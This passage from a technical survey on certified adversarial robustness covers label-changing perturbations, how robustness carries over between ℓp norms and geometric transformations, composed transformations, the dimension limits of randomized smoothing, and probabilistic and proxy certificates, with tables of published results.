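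CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is the borderline case, because changes of that size seem to alter the true label of a few pictures in a hundred. The theorem by Mangal and colleagues, which uses certified accuracy to bound accuracy under attack, requires that no change within ε alters a true label. These label changes probably have little effect on today's results, because certified accuracy at 8/255 is still far below 97%. The pictures in the study also had no certificates, since the network's answer had changed. But a network with 100% certified accuracy at 8/255 would have to be wrong about the 280 altered pictures on which people agreed with the attacked network. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing pictures with invalid altered versions from the benchmark, which raises their own network's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%.

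### Rotated signs and edited sentences

A perturbation set defined by a named transformation, such as rotation, can still include changes that alter the right answer. A "6" turned by 180 degrees is a "9", so a model certified to label a six as "6" at every rotation would be wrong about nines. The published certificates cover rotations of up to 30 degrees, which don't turn either digit into the other. Tramèr and colleagues assumed that rotations of up to 20 degrees preserve a digit's label, and discarded any example for which people disagreed.

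The same 30-degree limit can be too large for other symbols. A plus sign turned by 45 degrees is a multiplication sign. At 30 degrees it is closer to a multiplication sign than to an upright plus, so the certificate would cover pictures that many people would read differently. For a system that reads the needle on a dial, even a small rotation of the needle changes the right answer. The safe range depends on the task, but an engineer can usually see where it ends when the limit is an angle. Choosing a safe ℓ2 radius requires a search for the nearest picture with a different right answer.

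This problem is harder to avoid in text. An image certificate's radius can be made so small that no change within it alters the correct label. But a text certificate has to cover at least one edit, which can be enough to reverse a sentence's meaning, as in the film review described earlier. Tramèr and colleagues compare their hand-made digits to work by Kaushik and others, who asked people to change a document's meaning with as few edits as possible.

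### Training on changes known to be harmless

Tramèr and colleagues suggest that data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training inputs with their original labels, can make invariance failures less likely. In their artificial problem, someone who knows that x₂ is irrelevant could randomize it in every training example. x₂ would then no longer predict the label, so a classifier would have to rely on x₁.

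The MNIST experiment used small rotations and shifts, which people know to be harmless. The training procedure applied ten random combinations of these to each digit, attacked each result with ℓ∞ changes of up to ε, and trained the network on the most damaging one. As ε grew towards 0.4, the networks became less able to give all the attacked pictures their original labels. This is desirable, because a rotated or shifted digit with a large ℓ∞ change may really be another digit. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often on the label-changing pictures, but those also trained on large ℓ∞ changes still did worse than an undefended network.

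*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) found no existing method that improved robustness to invariance failures while preserving robustness to ordinary adversarial examples.

Standard training at 16/255 may require a network to output "frog" for a picture that has begun to look like a deer. For one standard method, doubling the perturbation size in training from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 81.1% to 64.9%. Addepalli and colleagues tried to avoid this conflict by treating changes that probably preserve the label differently from changes that probably alter it. They use LPIPS to create large changes of the first kind and train the network to keep its prediction on those. For the second kind, they let the prediction move part of the way towards the new class. Since nobody can label every altered picture during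 training, they use the network's own prediction in place of a human label.

This improved accuracy under attack at both 8/255 and 16/255, but it does not provide a certificate. If the training succeeds, the network's answer should change somewhere in the larger ball, so a certificate for the whole ball should fail. A useful certificate would cover only the pictures that keep their label. By the alignment lemma, separating those pictures from the rest is in general as hard as the original classification task.

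## Whether robustness to one family carries over to another

A certificate for a small, safe set of perturbations would be more useful if the model were also robust to changes outside that set. A norm ball contains smaller balls in every other norm, so its certificate covers those too. Outside the ball, training for one family might make a network robust to others, but only measurements can show whether it does.

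### What one norm guarantees for another

Cullen and colleagues state the conversion between norms as a theorem. For inputs made of d numbers, a certificate of radius r in the ℓp norm also covers every change whose ℓq size is at most

r × min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1),

where 1/∞ counts as zero. A CIFAR-10 picture has d = 3,072 colour values, and the square root of 3,072 is about 55.4. An ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5/55.4 ≈ 0.009, or about 2.3/255. In the other direction the minimum is 1, so an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of 8/255, which is only 0.031.

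| Certificate on CIFAR-10 | Guaranteed ℓ1 radius | Guaranteed ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, radius 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.018 | 0.08/255 |
| ℓ2, radius 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| ℓ∞, radius 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 8/255 |

Geometry alone gives no stronger guarantee, because an attacker can choose how to spread the change across the image. A change of 9/255 to a single colour value has an ℓ2 length of only 0.035 but falls outside the ℓ∞ ball. A change of 3/255 to every value stays well inside the ℓ∞ ball but has an ℓ2 length of 0.65.

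Attacks found within one norm's ball can lie outside another's. Jiang and colleagues attacked an ordinary MNIST network about 10,000 times in each of two norms, limiting perturbations to 0.1 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. All of the ℓ∞ attacks fell outside the ℓ2 ball, and 99% of the ℓ2 attacks fell outside the ℓ∞ ball.

Certificates for two norms together guarantee slightly larger radii for the norms in between than either does alone. Croce and Hein (2019) derived these radii for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ certificates in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*. For an ℓ1 radius of 1.0 and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, their formula gives an ℓ2 radius of 0.036, compared with 0.031 from ℓ∞ alone.

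The guaranteed ℓ2 radius is much larger, at 0.177, for a linear classifier, because its decision boundary is flat. If two pictures lie on the same side of a flat boundary, so does every picture on the straight line between them. The two certificates therefore also cover every picture on a straight line from one ball to the other.

A ReLU network is linear only within regions where no neuron switches on or off. In the toy network from the first section, the region around the picture ends at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.025, although the answer doesn't change until 0.125. Croce and Hein therefore added a training penalty that pushes both the edges of the region and the decision boundary away from each training picture, in ℓ1 and in ℓ∞. They report the first networks with provable robustness in every ℓp norm from ℓ1 to ℓ∞.

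Even 0.177 is well below the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Croce and Hein later make the same point in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021), where they say that robustness in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls they used there would not be enough on its own for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

### How two families can conflict

Robustness to one family can even require vulnerability to another. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves this for an artificial problem with two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. For example, the strong feature might equal the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise, while each of 10,000 weak features equals 0.02 times the class plus random noise with standard deviation 1.

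A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the class, but the sum of all 10,000 averages 200 for one class and −200 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100. The sign of the sum gives the right class 97.7% of the time. The table compares a classifier that uses only the strong feature with one that uses only this sum.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Under ℓ∞ changes up to 0.04 | Under ℓ1 changes up to 2 |
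|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

The ℓ∞ attacker can shift the sum by 400 by moving every weak feature by 0.04, but cannot flip the strong feature. The ℓ1 attacker can flip it, but can shift the sum by at most 2.

No classifier can resist both attacks. Suppose the ℓ∞ attacker lowers every weak feature of class +1 inputs by 0.04. The strong feature still indicates +1, but the weak features now look like those of class −1. If the ℓ1 attacker flips the strong feature of class −1 inputs, the resulting inputs have exactly the same distribution. Whichever class a classifier assigns to these inputs, it is wrong about one of the two groups. Its average error over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, no better than random guessing.

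Tramèr and Boneh prove that almost the same conflict exists between ℓ∞ changes and small rotations and shifts, which can hide the strong feature by moving it among the weak ones. They credit earlier papers with narrower results, for linear classifiers and for data on concentric spheres, but theirs appears to be the first general statement of the problem. They also caution that the data in the example are much simpler than photographs. Its attacks are strong enough to make the two classes overlap, whereas photographs of different classes may be far enough apart for one classifier to resist both attacks.

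They did find a conflict on CIFAR-10, though a milder one, in experiments that measured robustness with attacks rather than certificates. A network trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 resisted them on 71.0% of the pictures. This fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes for each picture, and to 8.7% when the choice was between ℓ∞ changes and rotations or shifts. Training against ℓ1 changes carried over much better, and that network resisted the ℓ∞ attacks on 53.4% of the pictures. A network trained only against rotations and shifts resisted none of the ℓ∞ attacks.

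Training on the more damaging of two attacks for each image raised one figure from 16.4% to 61.1% and the other from 8.7% to 65.7%. Networks can therefore learn much of the robustness to both families at once, but they rarely become robust to a family they weren't trained on.

The MNIST results show one reason robustness to ℓ∞ changes may not carry over to ℓ1 or ℓ2 changes. Most pixels in a digit are black, and the ℓ∞-trained network had learned to ignore brightness below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.3, raising a black pixel by 0.3 has no effect, so the network is robust to ℓ∞ changes of that size. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on a few pixels and raise them far above the threshold.

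This trick also made the standard attack fail. The network's output is flat below the threshold, so the attack had no slope to follow and the network looked robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes. Attacks that don't use slopes broke it easily. Even a network trained on all three norms resisted them on only about half of the digits. Tests that rely on attacks can therefore show robustness carrying over when it does not.

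### Certificates for several norms at once

Jiang and colleagues measured carry-over with certificates. Their main measure is union certified accuracy, which counts a test picture only if the network has certificates for the right answer in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls alike. Their training framework, CURE, extends SABR, a method that searches the ℓ∞ ball for a damaging picture and then pushes a small box around that picture through the network with interval bounds. They built a similar loss for ℓ2 and tried three ways of combining the two:

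- **Joint** adds the ℓ∞ loss and the ℓ2 loss, with equal weights in the main experiments.
- **Max** uses only the larger of the two losses.
- **Random** splits each batch of training pictures in half and uses one norm for each half. On MNIST it took 101 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 155 for Joint.

They then added bound alignment, because the two kinds of certificate may cover different pictures. If 40% of pictures have an ℓ∞ certificate and 40% have an ℓ2 certificate, the union accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 40%. For each picture that already has a certificate in one norm, the method compares the guaranteed lead of the right class over every other class under the two norms. It converts each set of leads into a probability distribution and penalises the difference between the two distributions. This penalty favours networks with similar safety margins in both norms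 on the same pictures.

CURE-Scratch combines the Max loss, bound alignment, and the parts of ordinary training updates that point in a similar direction to the certified updates. CURE-Finetune starts from an ℓ∞-trained network and trains it further with bound alignment. The table gives certified accuracies on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at perturbation sizes of 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 1.0 in ℓ1.

| Training | Union | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Ordinary accuracy |
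|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 3.5% | 3.8% | 6.0% | 36.3% | 51.8% |
| ℓ2 only | 0.0% | 75.8% | 56.5% | 0.0% | 78.6% |
| CURE-Joint | 21.4% | 38.6% | 34.0% | 23.9% | 51.3% |
| CURE-Max | 16.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% | 33.9% | 51.5% |
| CURE-Random | 24.0% | 34.6% | 28.0% | 28.9% | 53.0% |
| CURE-Scratch | 26.3% | 32.0% | 28.1% | 34.2% | 49.5% |
| CURE-Finetune | 29.3% | 34.8% | 30.8% | 30.2% | 40.2% |

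At these sizes, training for ℓ∞ gives almost no ℓ2 certificates, and training for ℓ2 gives no ℓ∞ certificates. But a network trained for ℓ2 also has ℓ1 certificates for nearly every picture it classifies correctly.

Compared with ℓ∞ training alone, the best version of CURE raised union accuracy from 3.5% to 29.3% on CIFAR-10, from 38.5% to 70.5% on MNIST, and from 12.9% to 23.5% on TinyImageNet. The paper's abstract presents these gains of 25.8, 32.0 and 10.6 points as if they were the final accuracies. The TinyImageNet figures come from only 170 images, so they could be off by about six points.

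In 2019, Croce and Hein trained networks with deterministic certificates for all of the norms that CURE covers, although Jiang and colleagues later called CURE the first deterministic framework for certified robustness to several norms.

Carry-over also depends on the size of the changes. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, the CIFAR-10 network trained only for ℓ∞ had a certified accuracy of 67.3% for ℓ2 and a union accuracy of 60.3%. CURE-Scratch had a union accuracy of 61.2%, a difference that could be due to chance with 1,000 images. Geometry doesn't explain why carry-over works so much better at these radii, because the ℓ2 radius is 32 times the ℓ∞ radius, compared with 16 times at the larger sizes. Carry-over was weaker on CIFAR-100, where ℓ∞ training at the same small radii gave a union accuracy of 14.8%, compared with 30.4% for CURE-Scratch.

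Some of the zeros probably come from loose bounds rather than network failures, as the ℓ2 training figures in the next table suggest.

### Certified rotations and patches

Jiang and colleagues also certified their networks for changes that none of the training had included. They used a separate verifier for rotations and similar transformations. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 networks trained at the larger sizes.

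| Largest change | ℓ∞ only | ℓ2 only | CURE-Joint | CURE-Scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation 10° | 27.8% | 36.6% | 35.0% | 34.2% |
| Rotation 2°, shear 2% | 33.2% | 0.0% | 41.4% | 39.6% |
| Scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 23.3% | 0.0% | 28.2% | 24.9% |
| Average | 28.1% | 12.2% | 34.9% | 32.9% |

Training for both norms raised the average by up to 6.8 points over ℓ∞ training. CURE-Joint achieved the best result, although the paper's table caption names CURE-Scratch. On MNIST the average rose only from 63.4% to 64.0%.

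The ℓ2-trained network is certified on 36.6% of the pictures under rotations up to ten degrees, but on none under rotations up to two degrees with a 2% slant. Such a slight slant is unlikely to cause errors on every picture, so the bounds were probably too loose.

Results against patches were less consistent. The attacker could replace any two-by-two-pixel square, a change far outside all three norm balls. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training and ℓ2 training both gave 0.0% certified accuracy. CURE-Random reached 16.0% and CURE-Scratch 10.1%, but CURE-Joint and CURE-Max reached only 0.2% and 0.1%. All four CURE methods train for the same two norms, so training for both norms cannot fully explain the gains. On MNIST, ℓ∞ training alone certified 68.9% of the digits against patches, and CURE-Scratch raised this to 77.4%.

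Robustness carried over less in the opposite direction, from geometric to norm perturbations. Three CIFAR-10 networks trained for certified geometric robustness had union accuracies of 1.6%, 18.1% and 21.5% at the small norm sizes, compared with 60.3% for ℓ∞ training. Their ℓ2 accuracies are all 22.8% and their ℓ1 accuracies are all 38.0%, which looks like a copying error. Their ℓ∞ accuracies differ, and the highest is only 33.2%.

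### Attacks left out of training

Tests of uncertified networks cover a wider range of changes. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) attacked networks with six kinds of change: ℓ1 changes, elastic warping, JPEG compression errors, fog, snow and a striped noise pattern. They searched for the most damaging version of each, such as the arrangement of snowflakes most likely to fool the network. They scored a network's accuracy over six attack sizes as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by training against that same attack. A score of 100 means that the network resists the attack as well as if it had been trained against it.

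On 100 classes of ImageNet, an ordinary network had an average score of 14.0. Training against ℓ∞ changes of size 4, on a brightness scale of 255, raised the average to 42.3. Increasing the size to 32 lowered it to 31.8, even though the score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1. The best average, 50.7, came from training against ℓ2 changes.

Norm training carried over to the other attacks, but gave only about half the protection of training against each attack directly. The decline at larger ℓ∞ sizes fits the certified results on CIFAR-10, where ℓ∞ training at 2/255 carried over to ℓ2 but training at 8/255 hardly did.

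Kang and colleagues also warn against testing at a single perturbation size. One of their ℓ2-trained networks seemed to resist small elastic warps well, but tests with larger warps showed that its robustness had not carried over.

More recent tests, which also used attacks, show similar gaps across several norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) examined ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Their accuracy under ℓ∞ attack was 12.3 points higher than their average accuracy across norms, and 23.5 points higher than their accuracy in the worst norm. The ℓ∞-trained models were weakest against ℓ1 attacks, as in the experiments by Tramèr and Boneh.

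Even with training for all three norms, accuracy under attack remains low on harder datasets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialised networks and chooses among them for each picture. Its accuracy under the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks was 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods. On 100 classes of ImageNet, it was 39.65%, compared with 73.58% on unaltered pictures.

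Networks score higher when nobody chooses the changes to cause errors. *Generalist++* (2025) reports that a network with standard adversarial training correctly classified 75.20% of CIFAR-10 pictures with unseen corruptions, and 41.44% of such pictures from CIFAR-100. Only part of this accuracy carries over from adversarial training, because ordinary networks also classify many corrupted pictures correctly. In the TSS tests described earlier, an ordinary network classified 53.9% correctly even with severe corruptions.

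*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) proposes a broader test that covers 23 types of adversarial and common perturbations on six datasets, but acknowledges that the test still differs from real-world conditions.

Some evidence suggests that robustness carries over in text too. Jiang and colleagues used CURE to train BERT, an older language model, to judge whether film reviews are positive. They trained it on norm-bounded changes to its internal representation of the text, then attacked it by substituting words. Its accuracy under one such attack was 28.4%, compared with 16.8% after ℓ∞ training, and under another it was 17.6%, compared with 9.4%. They could not certify a model of this size, so these results are empirical, and the attacks still succeeded on most of the reviews.

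### Are norms the basis for other kinds of robustness?

Jiang and colleagues conclude that their results confirm Mangal and colleagues' claim that ℓp robustness is the "bedrock" for other kinds. They suspect that norm-bounded changes can approximate many other changes. As evidence, they report that CURE-Scratch's output bounds overlap more with those of a geometrically trained network than an ℓ∞-trained network's do (0.277 compared with 0.141 for ten-degree rotations). This shows that CURE-Scratch behaves more like the geometrically trained network, but not that ℓp robustness is the cause.

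The certified evidence supports a weaker claim. Adding a second norm raised the average for geometric changes on CIFAR-10 from 28.1% to 34.9%, so about two thirds of the pictures still had no certificate, even for changes most people would barely notice. Some of the 28.1% may be carry-over from ℓ∞ training, but measuring that would require a comparison with a network that had no robust training. Results for patches improved from zero, but only in some versions of the method. On MNIST, results for geometric changes started at 63.4% and hardly improved.

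Robustness carried over from another family is also weaker than what methods built for a particular transformation achieve. DeepG and Super-DeepG certified 62.5% to 65% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations up to ten degrees, while the best network tested by Jiang and colleagues reached 36.6%. The comparison is rough because the networks and verifiers differ.

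## What a broader family costs

Robustness to one family of perturbations does not carry over to others reliably enough to replace wider certificates, so the remaining option is to include more changes in S(x). A certificate can do this by raising the maximum perturbation size in one family, taking the union of several families, or composing them, which allows several changes in sequence.

### Union and composition

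Suppose a network has one certificate for rotations of a picture up to ten degrees and another for brightness changes up to 0.1. Together they cover the union, which contains every picture with one of these changes. They do not cover both changes at once, such as a five-degree rotation with a dimming of 0.05, even though each change is half the permitted size. Separate certificates for an image and its text have the same gap. On a graph of angle against brightness change, the union is a cross centered on the original picture, and the composition, which allows both changes at once, is the whole rectangle around it.

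Suppose the right answer leads by 0.25, and each degree of rotation or 0.01 of dimming lowers that margin by 0.015. Rotating by ten degrees leaves a margin of 0.10, and so does dimming by 0.1. Doing both leaves −0.05, so the answer changes even though the separate certificates for rotation and dimming are both correct.

Real networks also fail this way. Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a grid of transformations. It correctly classified 91.6% of the test pictures under every contrast change they tried, up to 40%, and 58.4% under every brightness change up to 40%, but none under every combination of the two. If all the tests used the same pictures, at least half of them survived both changes separately. On MNIST, with limits of 50%, at least 96.6% survived both changes separately and 8.4% survived the combination.

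The MNIST result probably occurs because reducing contrast and then brightness can erase the digit. Halving the contrast lowers a white stroke from 1 to 0.5, and lowering the brightness by 0.5 then brings it to 0. If the software cuts off negative values, the background is also 0 and the whole picture is black. Composing two families that each preserve the true label can therefore destroy it. The order also matters, since dimming first and then halving the contrast would leave the stroke at 0.25. TSS, the smoothing method for named transformations, does not cut values off, so the background falls to −0.5 and the stroke stays visible against it. With the same limits, Li, Rimanic and colleagues certified 97.6% of the digits.

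### Larger sizes

For a fixed model, certified accuracy cannot rise as the perturbation set grows, because each larger set contains the smaller ones. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reports that one smoothed ImageNet classifier has a certified accuracy of 56.1% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, 47.6% at 0.5 and 41.1% at 0.75. The noise level is the same throughout, so the drop comes entirely from enlarging the set.

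Smoothing also needs more noise to certify perturbations beyond a certain size, because even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius at a given noise level. Li, Rimanic and colleagues tested shifts of up to 100 pixels on ImageNet and certified no pictures with noise of 20 pixels, 50.0% with 30 and 55.4% with 40. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed, because a shifted photograph is still easy to recognise.

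Their rotation certificates use noise on the pixels instead, which does more damage. For rotations up to 30 degrees, doubling the noise level from 0.25 to 0.5 raised certified accuracy from 9.8% to 30.4% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 55.6% to 46.2%. Doubling it again to 1.0 lowered certified accuracy to 20.0% and ordinary accuracy to 32.2%.

### Looser bounds and more pieces

Bound propagation has a different problem, which the toy network from the first section illustrates. For ℓ∞ changes of size s, the network's true smallest margin is 0.25 − 2s, but the interval bound is 0.25 − 4s, so the error is 2s and grows with the size of the change. The interval certificate stops at s = 0.0625, half the size at which the answer changes.

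On CIFAR-10, DeepG's certified accuracy fell from 62.5% for rotations up to 10 degrees to 10.6% for rotations up to 30 degrees, and an interval method's fell from 20.2% to zero. Loose bounds may not be the only cause, because Li, Rimanic and colleagues limited these tools to 1,000 seconds per picture, and an ordinary network's accuracy under attack also fell over the same range, from 65.4% to 21.4%.

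Cutting the range into pieces works well for a single parameter, but the number of pieces multiplies with every parameter added. With 100 pieces for each parameter, the number of checks is:

- 100 for an angle
- 10,000 for an angle and a brightness change
- 1,000,000 for an angle, a brightness change and a scaling factor

At a hundredth of a second per check, roughly Super-DeepG's speed on MNIST, 100 checks take one second per picture, 10,000 take 100 seconds, and a million take almost three hours. A tool can save time by splitting the range of perturbations only where the bound fails, but the number of pieces still multiplies wherever the proof is difficult.

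TSS avoids some of this multiplication. It needs a grid of sampled angles for rotation, but it can handle brightness by adding noise to the brightness parameter, so combining the two doesn't require a second grid. Combining rotation with scaling would require one, because both blend neighbouring pixels. If each needed 556 samples, the combination would need about 309,000. This may be why the published compositions include rotation with brightness and scaling with brightness, but not rotation with scaling.

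### How dimension limits smoothing

For norm balls, smoothing meets a limit that depends on the number of values in the input, d. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove that for p above 2 the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks in proportion to d^(1/p − 1/2). For ℓ∞ this is 1/√d. If the two most frequent classes have vote shares p₁ and p₂, the radius is at most

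(σ/(2√2)) × d^(1/p − 1/2) × (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂).

The theorem assumes that the noise on each value is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, which is symmetric about zero. It also assumes that p₁ is at least one half and that the certificate uses no information about the classifier except these two vote shares.

A certificate based only on vote shares has to hold even for a classifier that decides by the sum of all the pixel values. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.5, the noise in this sum has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √150,528 ≈ 194. An attacker who raises every value by 1/255 raises the sum by 590, or about three standard deviations, which is enough to overturn a 99% vote. In general, the attacker's effect on the sum grows with the number of pixel values, d, while the noise grows only with √d.

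The table gives ℓ∞ radii for σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 99% and 1%.

| Pictures | Number of values | Gaussian certificate | Limit for any noise the theorem covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 10.6/255 | 32/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 5.4/255 | 16/255 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.8/255 | 2.3/255 |

At this vote share, no other noise of the same strength could improve on Gaussian noise by more than a factor of about three. Some noises do much worse. Kumar and colleagues show that uniform noise between −b and b gives an ℓ∞ radius below 2b/d and an ℓ2 radius below 2b/√d. For b = 0.5 on ImageNet, the ℓ2 limit is 0.0026. Uniform noise gave the best ℓ1 certificates in the experiments described earlier, so certifying a union of ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls requires a compromise in the choice of noise.

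The theorem doesn't apply to bound propagation or Lipschitz certificates. It also matters little for smoothing over a transformation's parameters, since the dimension is then the number of parameters. Gaussian noise on three parameters certifies a ball, and a box with the same limit for each parameter fits inside a ball whose radius is 1.7 times that limit. Certifying this larger radius is a small burden compared with a million pieces.

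For ℓ2, the exponent is zero, so the theorem gives no decline with dimension. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a separate ℓ2 limit by Wu and others for any continuous noise symmetric about the origin. The limit is 5/√d times the radius of a ball whose share of the noise roughly matches the winning class's share of the vote. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, that radius grows as √d and cancels the 1/√d factor, although the paper concludes that the certified ℓ2 radius diminishes as d grows. With σ = 0.5 and a 99% vote, the limit is about 2.5 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

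For two-class problems, Yang and colleagues prove a related barrier for every smoothing technique that uses only the probability of the right answer. They say it is unclear whether an equally strong barrier exists for more than two classes.

A certificate can also use more information about the classifier. Li, Zhang and colleagues (*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, 2022) take a second vote using only the shorter noise patterns. If the classifier rarely errs on these, its errors must lie far from the picture, which rules out the standard proof's worst case of a flat boundary close to the picture. They prove that if the classifier makes no errors on the shorter patterns and d is large enough, a suitable noise certifies an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d. The corresponding ℓ∞ radius is 0.02σ, which no longer shrinks as d grows.

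With σ = 0.5, that guarantee is 3.9 on ImageNet, compared with 1.16 for the ordinary certificate at a 99% vote. At CIFAR-10's dimension the formula gives only 0.55, so the theoretical advantage exists only for large images. The certificates use the measured votes, so they do not depend on the no-errors assumption. In experiments with 100,000 samples, Li, Zhang and colleagues certified consistently larger radii than earlier methods did on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

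*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) likewise attributes these limits to current certificates, which ignore how the decision boundary curves. Collecting more information about the boundary takes extra computation during certification but doesn't lower the classifier's ordinary accuracy.

### Composed transformations in practice

TSS allows a comparison between single and composed transformations. The table gives certified accuracies, each measured on 500 pictures.

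| Transformation | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 87.0% | 70.0% |
| Brightness ±40% and contrast ±40% | 82.4% | 61.4% |
| Rotation ±30° | 63.6% | 30.4% |
| Rotation ±30° and brightness ±20% | 61.4% | 26.8% |
| Scaling ±30% | 58.8% | 26.4% |
| Scaling ±30% and brightness ±30% | 54.2% | 23.4% |

Adding a second transformation lowered accuracy by two to nine percentage points. The larger set of transformations may not explain the whole drop, because Li, Rimanic and colleagues trained classifiers for particular kinds of noise, so the classifiers differ between some rows.

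Combining blur, shifts, brightness and contrast reduced certified accuracy more. On ImageNet, it was 32.8% for blur up to a squared width of 10, shifts up to 10 pixels, and brightness and contrast changes up to 20%. Certified accuracy was higher for blur or shifts alone, even with much larger limits. It was 51.6% for blur at a squared width of 36 and 50.0% for shifts at 100 pixels. The classifier was right on 47.4% of the pictures under the strongest attacks on the combination, so up to 15 points of the shortfall may come from the proof.

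Composition also makes attacks more effective, so the certificate has more to protect against. On ImageNet, the ordinary network did about as well as TSS under attack by rotation alone. When the attacker could also change the brightness, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 21.2%, while TSS stayed at 36.8%. On CIFAR-10, rotations up to 30 degrees reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 21.4%. Adding brightness changes lowered it to 9.0%, and also adding a pixel change of ℓ2 length 0.05 lowered it to 0.4%. TSS still had 64.0% accuracy against all three combined.

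### A probability instead of a proof for every change

Another way to cover a broad family of perturbations is to weaken the guarantee. CC-Cert bounds the probability that a randomly chosen transformation changes a model's prediction. It works with any classifier that outputs class probabilities and with any transformation that software can apply, including compositions. The classifier needs only one run to make a prediction, whereas a smoothed classifier needs many.

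The method starts from the lead of the most probable class over the second. If the lead is 0.8 and no class probability changes by as much as half of that, the answer stays the same. For each random transformation, Pautov and colleagues measure Z, the largest change in any class probability. With d now standing for half the lead, a standard inequality gives

P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[e^(tZ)] / e^(td)

for any positive t. They estimate the average E[e^(tZ)] from 200 random transformations and choose the t that gives the smallest bound. They repeat this 30 times, take the largest of the 30 bounds, and divide it by 0.9 for safety. A picture has a certificate if the result is below a threshold such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻¹⁰.

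The certificate allows rare failures within the set, and an attacker who can choose the transformation may find one. How much this matters depends on the family. For angles chosen uniformly between −10 and 10 degrees, a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ means that the failing angles cover only 0.002 degrees in total. In a norm ball with thousands of dimensions, failures can be even less likely and still be easy for a directed attack to find.

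The probability also depends on the proof's assumption that the standard deviation of e^(tZ) is about as large as its average, which rules out very rare, very large changes. Suppose one transformation in a million flips the answer and the others have no effect. The 6,000 samples would miss it 99.4% of the time, and in those cases the method would report a probability far below 10⁻¹⁰ when the true value is 10⁻⁶. A Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this assumption because it uses only the number of failures, but it needs at least 10,000 samples to support a bound of 10⁻⁴.

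The table gives results for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 91.2% accuracy on unaltered pictures.

| Transformation | Correct under grid attack | Certified at 10⁻⁴ | Certified at 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation ±10° | 73.4% | 71.0% | 64.6% |
| Brightness ±40% | 58.4% | 55.2% | 47.8% |
| Both | 22.6% | 21.8% | 16.2% |

Certified accuracy is close to accuracy under attack, but it still drops a lot for the composition, even with the weaker guarantee. For scaling combined with brightness, certified accuracy was 10.4%, slightly above the 10.2% accuracy under the grid attack. If both figures come from the same test pictures, the attack fooled the network on at least one certified picture. This can happen when the certificate only bounds random transformations rather than the worst case.

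The method also takes a lot of computing time. Pautov and colleagues report 60 to 2,000 seconds for a run on CIFAR-10, depending on the transformation, while TSS usually took less than 200 seconds per picture.

### Proxy certificates

The proxy certificates in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* weaken the guarantee to save computation. They replace most of the votes in smoothing with a quick check on a single noisy copy of the input. The answer passes if the model's score for it exceeds a threshold λ. The published tests cover ℓ2 balls and edits to text, but not transformations such as rotation.

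Choosing λ takes a few hundred unlabelled inputs of the kind the system will receive:

1. **Certify.** Run the full smoothing certificate on each calibration input.
2. **Count.** For each value of λ, count the inputs that the full certificate rejects but the quick test approves.
3. **Choose.** Take the lowest λ for which this count plus one, divided by the number of inputs plus one, is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

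Here α is the permitted rate of false approvals, usually 5%. The formula lowers it to allow for an attacker who moves the input by up to r. With σ = 0.5, the lowered limit is 2.7% at r = 0.14 and 0.4% at r = 0.5. At r = 0.75 it is 0.08%, which is too low to meet with 500 calibration inputs, even with no false approvals, because 1/501 is about 0.2%.

The results on ImageNet follow the same pattern.

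| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy, smoothing | Certified accuracy, proxy | Measured false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% | 2.29% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% | 1.25% |
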